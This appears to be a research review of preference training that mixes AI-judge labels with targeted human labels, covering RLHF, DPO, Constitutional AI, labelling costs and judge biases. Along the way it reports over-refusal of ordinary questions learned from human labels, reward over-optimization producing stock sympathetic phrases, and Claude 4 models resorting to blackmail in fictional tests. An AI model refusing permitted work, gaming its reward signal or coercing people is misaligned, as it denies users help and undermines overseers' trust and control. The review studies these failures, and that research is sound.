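# Combining AI feedback with small amounts of targeted human feedback in language model training

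## How preference training works, and why two sources of feedback are combined

In preference training, developers teach a language model which answers are better than others. This stage follows pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers. Imitation is limited for qualities such as tone or tact, because nobody can write down the one correct answer. Most people can still look at two answers and pick the better one. Preference training uses these choices, each recorded as a preference label showing that one answer beat another for the same prompt.

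Labels come from either human feedback or AI feedback. The human labelers are typically paid contractors. AI feedback comes from a second language model, the AI judge, which compares the same two answers under written instructions. An AI judge can label hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but it tends to repeat its mistakes on every similar example. People are slower and more expensive, but they make different mistakes. This has led to interest in using AI feedback for most of the labels and a small amount of human feedback for whatever the AI judge gets wrong.

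### From one comparison to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, use a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, as their running example. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The person preferred the GPT-4 answer, and the label records only that choice. Only the pattern across many other pairs can show whether the name, the caution or the length of the answer was the reason.

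To turn labels into a training signal, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links scores to labels:

P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that people will pick the Ramaphosa answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of −log sigmoid(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer) over all the labels. At a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 for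 a label that agrees with the scores and 1.31 for a label that contradicts them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, known as the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the reference. When the reward model is trained on human labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, popularized RLHF with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors to write model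 answers and rank outputs. They trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then used another 31,000 prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward, the policy that best trades reward against drift has a closed formula. Solved for the reward, the formula gives β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula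 takes their difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

Loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, π is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer given the prompt, π₀ is the probability under the reference model, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. Training averages the loss over all labelled pairs. If β = 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 148 times (about e^5) likelier than it was and the rejected one 148 times less likely, the bracket equals 10, the sigmoid's input is 1, and the result is again 73%. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a factor of 148, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its words.

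The more the policy's current ranking of two answers disagrees with the label, the larger the update DPO makes. This focuses training on the policy's mistakes when the labels are correct, but a wrong label pushes the policy towards the worse answer, and pushes harder the more strongly the policy already prefers the better one.

### Over-optimization

A reward model only estimates the quality of an answer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, including ones the reward model overrates. With continued training, the score can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimization. Liu and colleagues list the usual symptoms as repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but people dislike.

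*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study of the effect. Its experiments used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, and then optimized against the proxies. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and later declined. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also account for the amount of preference data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Because of the logarithm, the limit set by the amount of data rises slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises that limit by a factor of about 1.4.

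That result assumes that labeling errors are random, and AI feedback can violate this assumption. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model both to supply the labels and to measure success, and they added only random errors. An AI judge can err in the same direction on similar examples, which is systematic bias. Training on more of its labels makes the reward model more like the judge, including the judge's bias, and the formula has no term for how much the judge's labels differ from those of the people it replaces.

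### When a model supplies the label

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the same pipeline, except that an AI judge rather than a person provides the labels. The term comes from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which the judge applies a written list of principles called a constitution. A typical judge prompt today contains the task, some criteria, perhaps a few worked examples, and the two answers. The judge writes out its reasoning and then picks the better answer. Because the order of the answers can affect the choice, developers run the comparison more than once. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 32 votes per pair with the order shuffled and used the majority vote.

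On helpfulness, 92% of those votes matched the majority for their pair, which shows that the votes were consistent but not that they were correct. Five people who each judge a pair correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, reach a correct majority 84% of the time. But 32 votes from a single judge that favors long answers mostly repeat the same bias. *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, offers the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. If this is right, even a modest number of human labels provides information that no number of AI labels can.

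### What a label costs

AI feedback is used despite its bias because it is much cheaper than human feedback. As of 2026, Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, and an AI label at under a cent, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as his example of a judge. Banerjee and colleagues calculated the prices more exactly. Their figure of $1.30 per human label is based on crowdworker costs in a 2022 project and covers only labour. Their AI price includes generating the prompts and answers, but almost all of it pays for the 32 votes, at about 0.03 cents each.

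Older estimates vary more. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared the cost of an AI judge with the list price of a Google labelling service. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, estimated the cost of having people or GPT-3.5 rank nine answers to one prompt. It gives about ¥150 for human ranking, but nine answers make 36 pairs, which would cost ¥227 at its own rate of ¥6.3 a pair. Either figure is out of date. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) has recent prices for an easier task, deciding whether a TikTok comment is hate speech, where a person has far less to read.

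| Source | Unit of work | Human | AI | Human price ÷ AI price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | one pair of summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | about 11 |
| Li and colleagues | ranking of nine answers | about ¥150 | ¥0.32 | about 470 |
| Lambert | one preference label | $1 or more | under $0.01 | over 100 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | one helpfulness pair | $1.30 | $0.0102 | about 130 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | one pair of summaries | $1.30 | $0.0194 | about 67 |
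| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | one short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 | about 80 |

For preference labels, then, a hundred to one is a fair working figure. Labels from experts would widen it.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested what the money buys. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, on budgets from $100 to $1,000. A thousand dollars pays for 769 human labels or close to 100,000 AI ones, and at every shared budget the AI-labelled data did as well or better. For helpfulness, human labels overtook the best AI-only result at $13,000, in two of the three models; for summaries they never did. (A language model judged these contests, which may flatter models that learned from AI labels.)

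The Banerjee experiments tested mixtures of human and AI labels on a $13,000 budget, with 95% to 99% of the money spent on human labels. On average, the mixtures did not beat the better of the two sources used alone. For summaries written by Llama-3.1-8B, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 59% for human labels alone and 72% for AI labels alone. Similarly, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reported that a policy trained on both kinds of feedback won 48% of comparisons with one trained only on human feedback. The human labels in the Banerjee experiments were an ordinary subset of an existing dataset and were not chosen for cases where the AI judge was likely to fail. The paper leaves small amounts of targeted human data as a question for future work.

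### The proposal, and five ways of carrying it out

The proposal is to use AI feedback for most of the behaviour that developers want, and human feedback where the AI judge fails. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, in which a general-purpose model labels every comparison and people correct the ones it has probably got wrong. If a human label costs $1.30 and an AI label costs one cent, labelling 100,000 comparisons costs $130,000 with people and $1,000 with an AI judge. Using the AI judge for all of them and adding human labels on 5% costs $7,500. Whether the extra $6,500 is well spent depends on whether developers can find the comparisons the judge gets wrong, and whether people can recognise its mistakes. Lambert reports that later academic work has moved in this direction, sending hard examples to people and the rest to a model, but that no study has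 examined the balance between the two across broad domains.

Researchers have tried five ways of combining the two sources.

- They divide the goals, so that people label for one (helpfulness, say) and the AI judge for another, as in Constitutional AI.
- They choose the examples, with an algorithm that searches for comparisons the AI judge has probably got wrong and sends only those to people.
- They correct the training loss, using a small human sample to estimate how far the AI labels lean and to offset the lean statistically.
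- They teach the AI judge, for instance by putting human examples into its prompt, as the developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) did when they gave their AI annotators the guideline for human annotators and up to eight labelled comparisons.
- They write a small dataset against one named failure and train the policy on it directly, an approach that Ouyang and colleagues trace to a value-targeted dataset from 2021.

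The word "hybrid" has different meanings in this literature. Xu and colleagues call their method a human-AI hybrid because people and a model share the labelling. The H in HRLAIF also stands for "hybrid", but there it means that an AI judge labels in stages, without any human preference labels. For a mathematics problem, the judge first checks each final answer against the known solution, and only then compares the reasoning.

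The "human" feedback in many experiments comes from a stand-in for live labellers. Aouad and colleagues describe a "real-world annotation setup" in which the annotator is a reward model. Xu and colleagues took their human corrections from the existing datasets that also supplied their all-human baseline. Real people made those judgements, but earlier and for another purpose. Stand-ins make experiments cheap and repeatable, but they can make a method look better than it would with live labellers. A model does not tire as people do, and it may make the same mistakes as the AI judge. Stored labels do not show how well people judge when they are given only hard comparisons. Some "human preference" datasets do not contain deliberate judgements of answers. The labels in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments. In helpfulness tests by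 Banerjee and colleagues, all three models did worse after training on this dataset than before.

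## Human labels for one goal and AI labels for another

In 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant by RLHF on two separate sets of human judgements, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, which meant avoiding offensive content and not helping users to do harm. The assistant was fairly safe, but it often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable message it could go on refusing for the rest of the conversation. That December, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept the human labels for helpfulness and replaced the harmlessness labels with AI feedback. This is the simplest way of combining the two sources, because the goal determines which source is used and nobody has to work out which individual comparisons need a person.

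The researchers first checked whether a language model could judge answers. They tested it on 438 pairs of answers. Of these, 221 came from an earlier project, on which models already scored well over 90%, and 217 were new and harder, mostly about subtle harms. Some of the new pairs included one harmless, useful answer and one evasive answer. Models of up to 52 billion parameters, prompted to reason step by step, came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers had written the test conversations themselves, so a high score meant agreement with a few people at Anthropic.

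### Critique, revision and comparison

The method has two stages. The first starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will assist with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to criticize its answer under a written principle, for instance by listing anything harmful, unethical or illegal in it. The model responds that using someone else's wifi invades their privacy. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advises against getting into the wifi and mentions the legal risk.

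Bai and colleagues ran this loop four times on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. People had written 42,496 of the prompts while trying to provoke earlier models, and a language model wrote the other 140,335 by imitating them. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on the revised answers. To keep it useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

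The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often wrong or overstated. In one example, about stealing from a grocery store, the fourth critique was that talk of the law might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the question suggested a child. Skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well in the largest models. Each further revision scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness on reward models trained on human labels.

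In the second stage, the model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge compares them. The judge sees the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle from a second set of 16, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers take the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word, rescale them to add up to one, and use the result as the label. If the judge gives A 60% and B 20%, with the rest on other words, the label is 75% for A. In a variant, the judge is the helpful model, which reasons in writing before it chooses. That model had learned from human helpfulness labels, so its labels also depended partly on human feedback.

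This produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and trained a single reward model, which they called a hybrid, on both sets. The model gives each answer one score, so it has to learn from the conversation when caution should count for more. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF, on the same prompts and nearly a million more written by a model.

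### What the human raters preferred

Crowdworkers judged the results by chatting with the models, where at each turn they saw answers from two different models and picked one. Across 24 versions of the models, they made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of comparisons.

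| Model | Helpfulness training | Harmlessness training | Raters' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only RLHF | human labels | none | more helpful and more harmful than the model trained on both sets of human labels |
| Helpful and harmless RLHF | human labels | human labels | safer than helpful-only RLHF, less helpful |
| Constitutional AI, first stage only | the helpful model's answers | revised answers | less helpful than both RLHF models; between them on harmlessness |
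| Constitutional AI, both stages | human labels | AI labels | the most harmless, at little cost in helpfulness |

At any level of helpfulness, models trained with AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than those trained entirely on human labels. Letting the AI judge reason in writing made the trained model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The results were less one-sided on a second measure. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, and used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 provocative prompts. By this score, the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels became steadily safer, like the Constitutional AI models, but its harmlessness Elo fell later in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which would have lowered its Elo because they had told raters,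 when two answers were equally harmless, to prefer the one that engaged with the question.

### Evasiveness learned from people

The paper's samples show the kind of answer the raters marked down. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the assistant trained on human labels replied, "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content". It also declined to say what the best career path is for a woman. The Constitutional AI model answered the first question by discussing unequal treatment in the justice system and the second by listing a range of careers.

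The refusals came from the human labels. In the earlier project, workers were told only to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal can hardly be harmful. Bai and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that workers baiting the model had to mark the more *harmful* answer at each step and would rarely have marked a refusal. In both cases the workers followed their instructions correctly, so more labels collected under the same instructions would have taught the assistant to refuse more reliably.

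This is systematic bias in human feedback. It fits poorly with the rule of thumb from Lambert's textbook that human labels are noisy but not very biased. That rule may be right about individual mistakes, which differ from worker to worker, but a bias that comes from the instructions affects everyone who follows them.

Evasiveness almost disappeared with AI harmlessness labels, but the first training stage may explain part of the drop. That stage started from a model that rarely refused anything, and its revised answers were rarely evasive. The AI judge then compared pairs written by a model trained on those revisions. If few of the pairs contained a flat refusal, the judge had few chances to reward one. The all-human baseline skipped the first stage and began reinforcement learning from a plain pre-trained model. A run that kept the first stage but used human harmlessness labels in the second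 would separate the effect of the first stage from that of the AI labels, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Stock phrases, and how the researchers reduced them

When Bai and colleagues trained for too long with AI feedback, the policy became harsh with users who asked provocative questions and added the same comforting phrases to most of its answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it appropriately said no and explained why, but then assured the user that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are". It suggested therapy to a user who asked whether Asians can be trusted. At least three of the published sample answers contain the words "I'm here to support you".

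This is over-optimization. The reward model scored sympathy and moral disapproval too highly, so the policy learned to produce more of both. The tone may have come from a first-stage principle that called for revising responses as a caring friend or therapist would, although the paper does not trace its source.

The researchers describe four fixes, the most direct of which was to rewrite the principles. Several of the published principles include an explicit instruction for the judge to avoid answers that are preachy, accusatory or condescending.

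They also drew one of 16 principles at random for each of the 182,831 comparisons, so each principle was used for about 11,400 labels. If the wording of one principle makes the judge favour, say, answers suitable for children, this affects only about a sixteenth of the labels. But random drawing cannot remove a preference that all the principles share, and many of these were similarly worded requests for politeness or respect.

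The other two repairs changed the labels themselves. A hard label records only the winner, as 1 or 0. A soft label keeps the judge's probability p that the first answer is better, and the training loss becomes

Loss = −p log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−d)

where d is the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) = p, that is, when d = log(p/(1 − p)). A soft label of 75% therefore asks for a gap of 1.1 between the two scores. With a hard label p is 1, the formula has no finite solution, and training keeps pushing the scores apart for as long as it runs. Soft labels gave much better results. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated: on their test questions, answers to which the judge gave about 70% were right about 70% of the time.

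That fix failed for the judge that reasoned in writing. After writing an argument that ends in "A", the judge gives A a probability close to 100%, even if the case was doubtful. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value above an upper limit or below a lower one with that limit. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% helped more, so they used the latter for the main results. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

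Under the formula, clamping a label from 99% to 60% reduces the target score gap from 4.6 to 0.41. For such a pair, the reward for switching from the worse answer to the better one shrinks by a factor of about eleven, while the penalty for drifting from the reference model stays the same. Clamping probably also changed the balance between the two goals. If people prefer one kind of answer to another 70% of the time, their hard labels average out to a gap of 0.85. That majority on helpfulness would then count for about twice as much as the judge's most confident label on harm. The paper does not discuss this side effect.

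Bai and colleagues judged the repairs largely by reading outputs, and they describe the improvements as qualitative. They do not report how often the stock phrases appeared before and after each change. Still, this part of the work comes closest to small, targeted human feedback. A few people read the policy's answers, noticed a specific fault and changed a few sentences of instruction, which the AI judge could then apply to every comparison.

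### A proposal that the experiment did not test

Bai and colleagues write that one reason to use AI supervision is that it leaves people free to provide "a small amount of legible, focused, high-quality oversight". This describes their approach to harmlessness, if the principles count as the oversight, but not their human labels for helpfulness. Those labels made up 43% of the reward model's data and, at the prices used earlier ($1.30 per human label and one cent per AI label), would account for about $176,000 of a $178,000 bill. They also covered the broader goal, since helpfulness includes every task a user might bring, while the AI judged only harm. The proposal would instead use AI labels for the broader goal and human labels for the narrower one.

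The experiment also cannot show whether combining human and AI labels worked better than using either source alone. It has an all-human baseline but no run with AI labels for both goals, which the researchers expected to be possible and left for later. No run had people correct some of the AI harmlessness labels. In a footnote, the researchers say they could have mixed human and AI labels for both goals, but chose not to because they wanted to demonstrate that AI labels could work for harmlessness without human ones.

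Even the comparison with the all-human baseline is inexact. The human harmlessness labels dated from a period when workers were rewarding evasive answers, but the workers who gave the final ratings were told to do the opposite. Bai and colleagues say the new instructions probably lowered the baseline's harmlessness score. The AI judge, by contrast, used principles written for the new project. The workforce had also changed, from freelancers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk to workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company.

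Interconnects' early commentary *Beyond human data* called for a missing experiment, a direct comparison between a reward model trained on human preferences and one trained on AI preferences. In a fair version, people would relabel the same pairs of answers under the new instructions, and both policies would then be trained from the same starting point. Banerjee and colleagues later ran broadly similar comparisons with smaller models, but they tested helpfulness and summaries, while Anthropic had used AI labels for harmlessness.

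The mismatch illustrates a practical advantage of AI feedback. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasiveness, its existing human labels no longer matched its goal, and replacing them would have meant paying people to label again. With an AI judge, developers can edit a principle and rerun the labeling. When Anthropic introduced the first Claude, which used an updated version of the principles, it added that training this way spares large numbers of people from reading disturbing material. That benefit is partial, because people still wrote the 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

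Bai and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the need for human feedback has a drawback, because it makes it easier for developers to release a model that few people have observed closely. Close observation can reveal problems such as the stock phrases, which somebody noticed by reading the answers.

### How developers divide the work now

By 2026, the division between human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness was no longer clear in Anthropic's own account. In January the company replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic, Claude uses this constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations, model answers and rankings of possible answers. The rankings are AI feedback in the 2022 sense. But the constitution covers helpfulness as well as ethics and safety, and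 nothing in it reserves helpfulness for human labellers. Anthropic did not say in the announcement what share of the preference data comes from people.

The new document, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, also differs in the form of its principles, favoring explained values over fixed rules in most cases. Its example of a bad rule is that Claude should always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, which is much like the therapy advice of 2022. A model that followed this rule even when it didn't help the user might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

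*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is an Anthropic study of why some Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. When Anthropic trained those models in 2025, the great majority of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF data from chats. That chat data contained no examples of a model using software tools on its own, which is what the tests involved. The researchers attribute much of the problem to this gap. They describe the data by its format and do not say there who labelled it, but better human or AI labels on the same chats would not have added the missing examples.

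Their reward model did little to close the gap. In one experiment, they had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI judge saw no misconduct. Misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting answers by the RLHF reward model's score did even worse, and they attributed this to the model's poor calibration in such situations.

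A method similar to the 2022 revision step worked much better. Claude wrote questions as if from users facing ethical dilemmas, drafted answers, and then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% without the rewriting. People provided the constitution, designed the pipeline and diagnosed what had gone wrong, while Claude produced the examples.

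Outside Anthropic, Lambert describes a division based more on the stage of training than on the goal. AI-written data has largely replaced human-written answers in supervised fine-tuning, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the tests and the correct answers. Preference labels are more contested. Academic studies often find AI labels about as good as human ones, yet leading developers still pay for human labels. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and to expect to add human feedback as the operation grows. He says nobody has studied whether human labels give finer control over a finished product or over a model's personality.

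His clearest example of a mixture is the chip maker NVIDIA, which has trained its Nemotron models with both AI feedback and human preference labels from the labelling company Scale AI, though he does not give the proportions. He also lists Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, and SmolLM 3, from the company Hugging Face, as openly documented models trained with DPO. He cites them as evidence that preference training improves a broad range of skills and does not discuss how much of their feedback came from humans.

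The criteria for AI feedback have meanwhile become more specific than a general constitution. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its rubric has five hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods, and five looser principles about clarity and style. An AI judge grades each answer against the rubric, which is usually also written by a model. People at Anthropic wrote all 32 principles by hand in 2022, whereas with rubrics people may write only the instructions for the model that writes the criteria.

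Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their human preference data private. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories regard it as a competitive advantage.

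## Which mistakes each source of feedback makes

Human feedback can correct an AI judge's mistakes only where people do not make the same ones, and vice versa. Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but systematic errors remain however many labels a developer collects from the same source.

### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose a labeller, human or AI, compares two answers to a prompt. Three things add up to the impression that decides the label:

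impression = d(x) + b(x) + e

For an example x, d(x) is how much better the first answer really is, b(x) is a bias that depends on the example, and e is noise that changes with each judgement and averages zero. The labeller picks the first answer if d(x) + b(x) + e is positive. Averaging n independent judgements divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n but does not change b(x).

Suppose a concise answer deserves one point more than a padded one on a ten-point scale, and each judgement of the difference has noise with a standard deviation of two points. A single unbiased judgement favours the concise answer 69% of the time, and the average of a hundred almost always does. If the judgements also have a bias of 1.5 points towards long answers, a single one is right 40% of the time, and the average of a hundred is right less than 1% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise but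 not the bias.

Random errors also do some damage, because they shrink the gap the reward model learns between the scores of the better and worse answers. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, an answer that should win with probability p will win with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. For p = 73%, flipping 10% of the labels lowers this probability to 68%, and flipping 30% lowers it to 59%. The better answer still wins most comparisons in both cases.

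In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and trained two reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Flipping a random 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily miss. Flipping a random 30% changed about 20% of its verdicts, while flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40%. Both datasets had the same number of wrong labels, but in the second all the close calls were wrong, so there were no correct labels on similar pairs to offset them. Larger models may tolerate more errors.

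Both AI and human labellers can be inconsistent or biased. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the success of RLAIF to consistent AI labellers, which are free of the noise, fatigue and disagreement found in crowdsourced data. But AI judges can contradict themselves on the same pair, and people can share a bias, like the crowdworkers whose instructions led them to reward refusals.

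### Formatting, length and order

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several biases in five judges from 2024 and 2025. Soumik built pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) and the other was plain prose. In another, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share against it, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge chose that answer every time.

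| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Length bias gets more attention in the literature, but formatting also had a large effect on four of these five judges, and on three of them its effect was much larger than that of length. The effect of length varied by judge, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. None of the five simply penalized long answers. When Soumik cut an answer short so that it was incomplete, they chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

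Formatting might make an answer easier to read, which would make preferring it reasonable. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is very small, but it suggests that human labels could correct the bias, since people seem to share it only weakly.

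AI judges in 2026 still tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. An answer twice as long as usual ranked 1.31 places higher, after the researchers adjusted for the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. This does not prove that the judges are biased, because a longer medical answer may contain more that a doctor needs. The study has no human ranking to compare with because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

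Studies of answer order have found very different amounts of position bias, but they tested it in different ways. Soumik found almost none using two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used answers from different models and older open judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 55% of pairs, and on 79% when Gemma was the judge. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on only half of the pairs, so a higher rate means that the judges were often following the position of the answers.

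Developers can correct for position bias without human feedback, because they decide which answer comes first. Shuffling the order turns the bias into random error, and running each comparison in both orders cancels it. But running both orders can lose information. If the judge picks the same position both times, the two verdicts add up to a tie, which hides any real preference the judge had. Developers cannot shuffle length or formatting, because these are part of the answer.

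Better prompting also helps. Soumik had judges compare each pair of answers in both orders, gave them a list of criteria, and asked them to reason step by step. Together, these changes raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels by 11.5 points on a standard set of comparisons. Even so, no judge agreed with the human labels more than 71% of the time. Some of the remaining mismatches come from human error or from people disagreeing with each other, so the judges were not necessarily wrong in all of them.

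### Do judges prefer their own answers?

All eight judges in Ansari and colleagues' medical study favoured their own answers, ranking them higher than the other seven judges did on average. The mean difference was 1.22 places, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This measure keeps the answer fixed and changes only the judge, so a model does not look biased merely because it writes well. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also tended to rank that answer first. Its bias was a fairly modest 0.97 places. Removing the grading criteria made little difference. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so the bias cannot come mainly from seeing a familiar name.

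Awuni and colleagues found a similar effect between related models. No judge rated its own answers, but judges gave answers from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, because judges assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from their own family. Accounting for that difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

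Other researchers argue that much of what looks like self-preference has another cause. A judge that gets a question wrong may also be unable to see what is wrong with its answer, and an equally poor answer from another model would mislead it just as easily. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on models from 2025 and earlier by taking cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replacing it with an equally poor answer from another model.

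On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of being the better one, only 7 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. More of the effect remained in Qwen 2.5 32B, with 12 of 22 points left after the same comparison. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated earlier experiments, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

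Two tests with recent models found no clear self-preference. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded how accurately models used software tools, and a program checked the grades. GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 0.012 on average, well within the range of its errors on four other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) covers ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven rated their own selections higher than those of others, but no significant self-preference remained after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges whose ratings barely distinguished good selections from bad ones.

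The tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Tool use has a checkable result, which leaves less room for taste than medical advice does. The medical study also used the other AI judges as its reference, so it cannot distinguish a bias toward familiar style from a blind spot that a judge shares with its own answer. This matters for preference training because a judge from another model family could correct a style bias, but if the question is too hard for both judges, somebody has to supply the missing knowledge.

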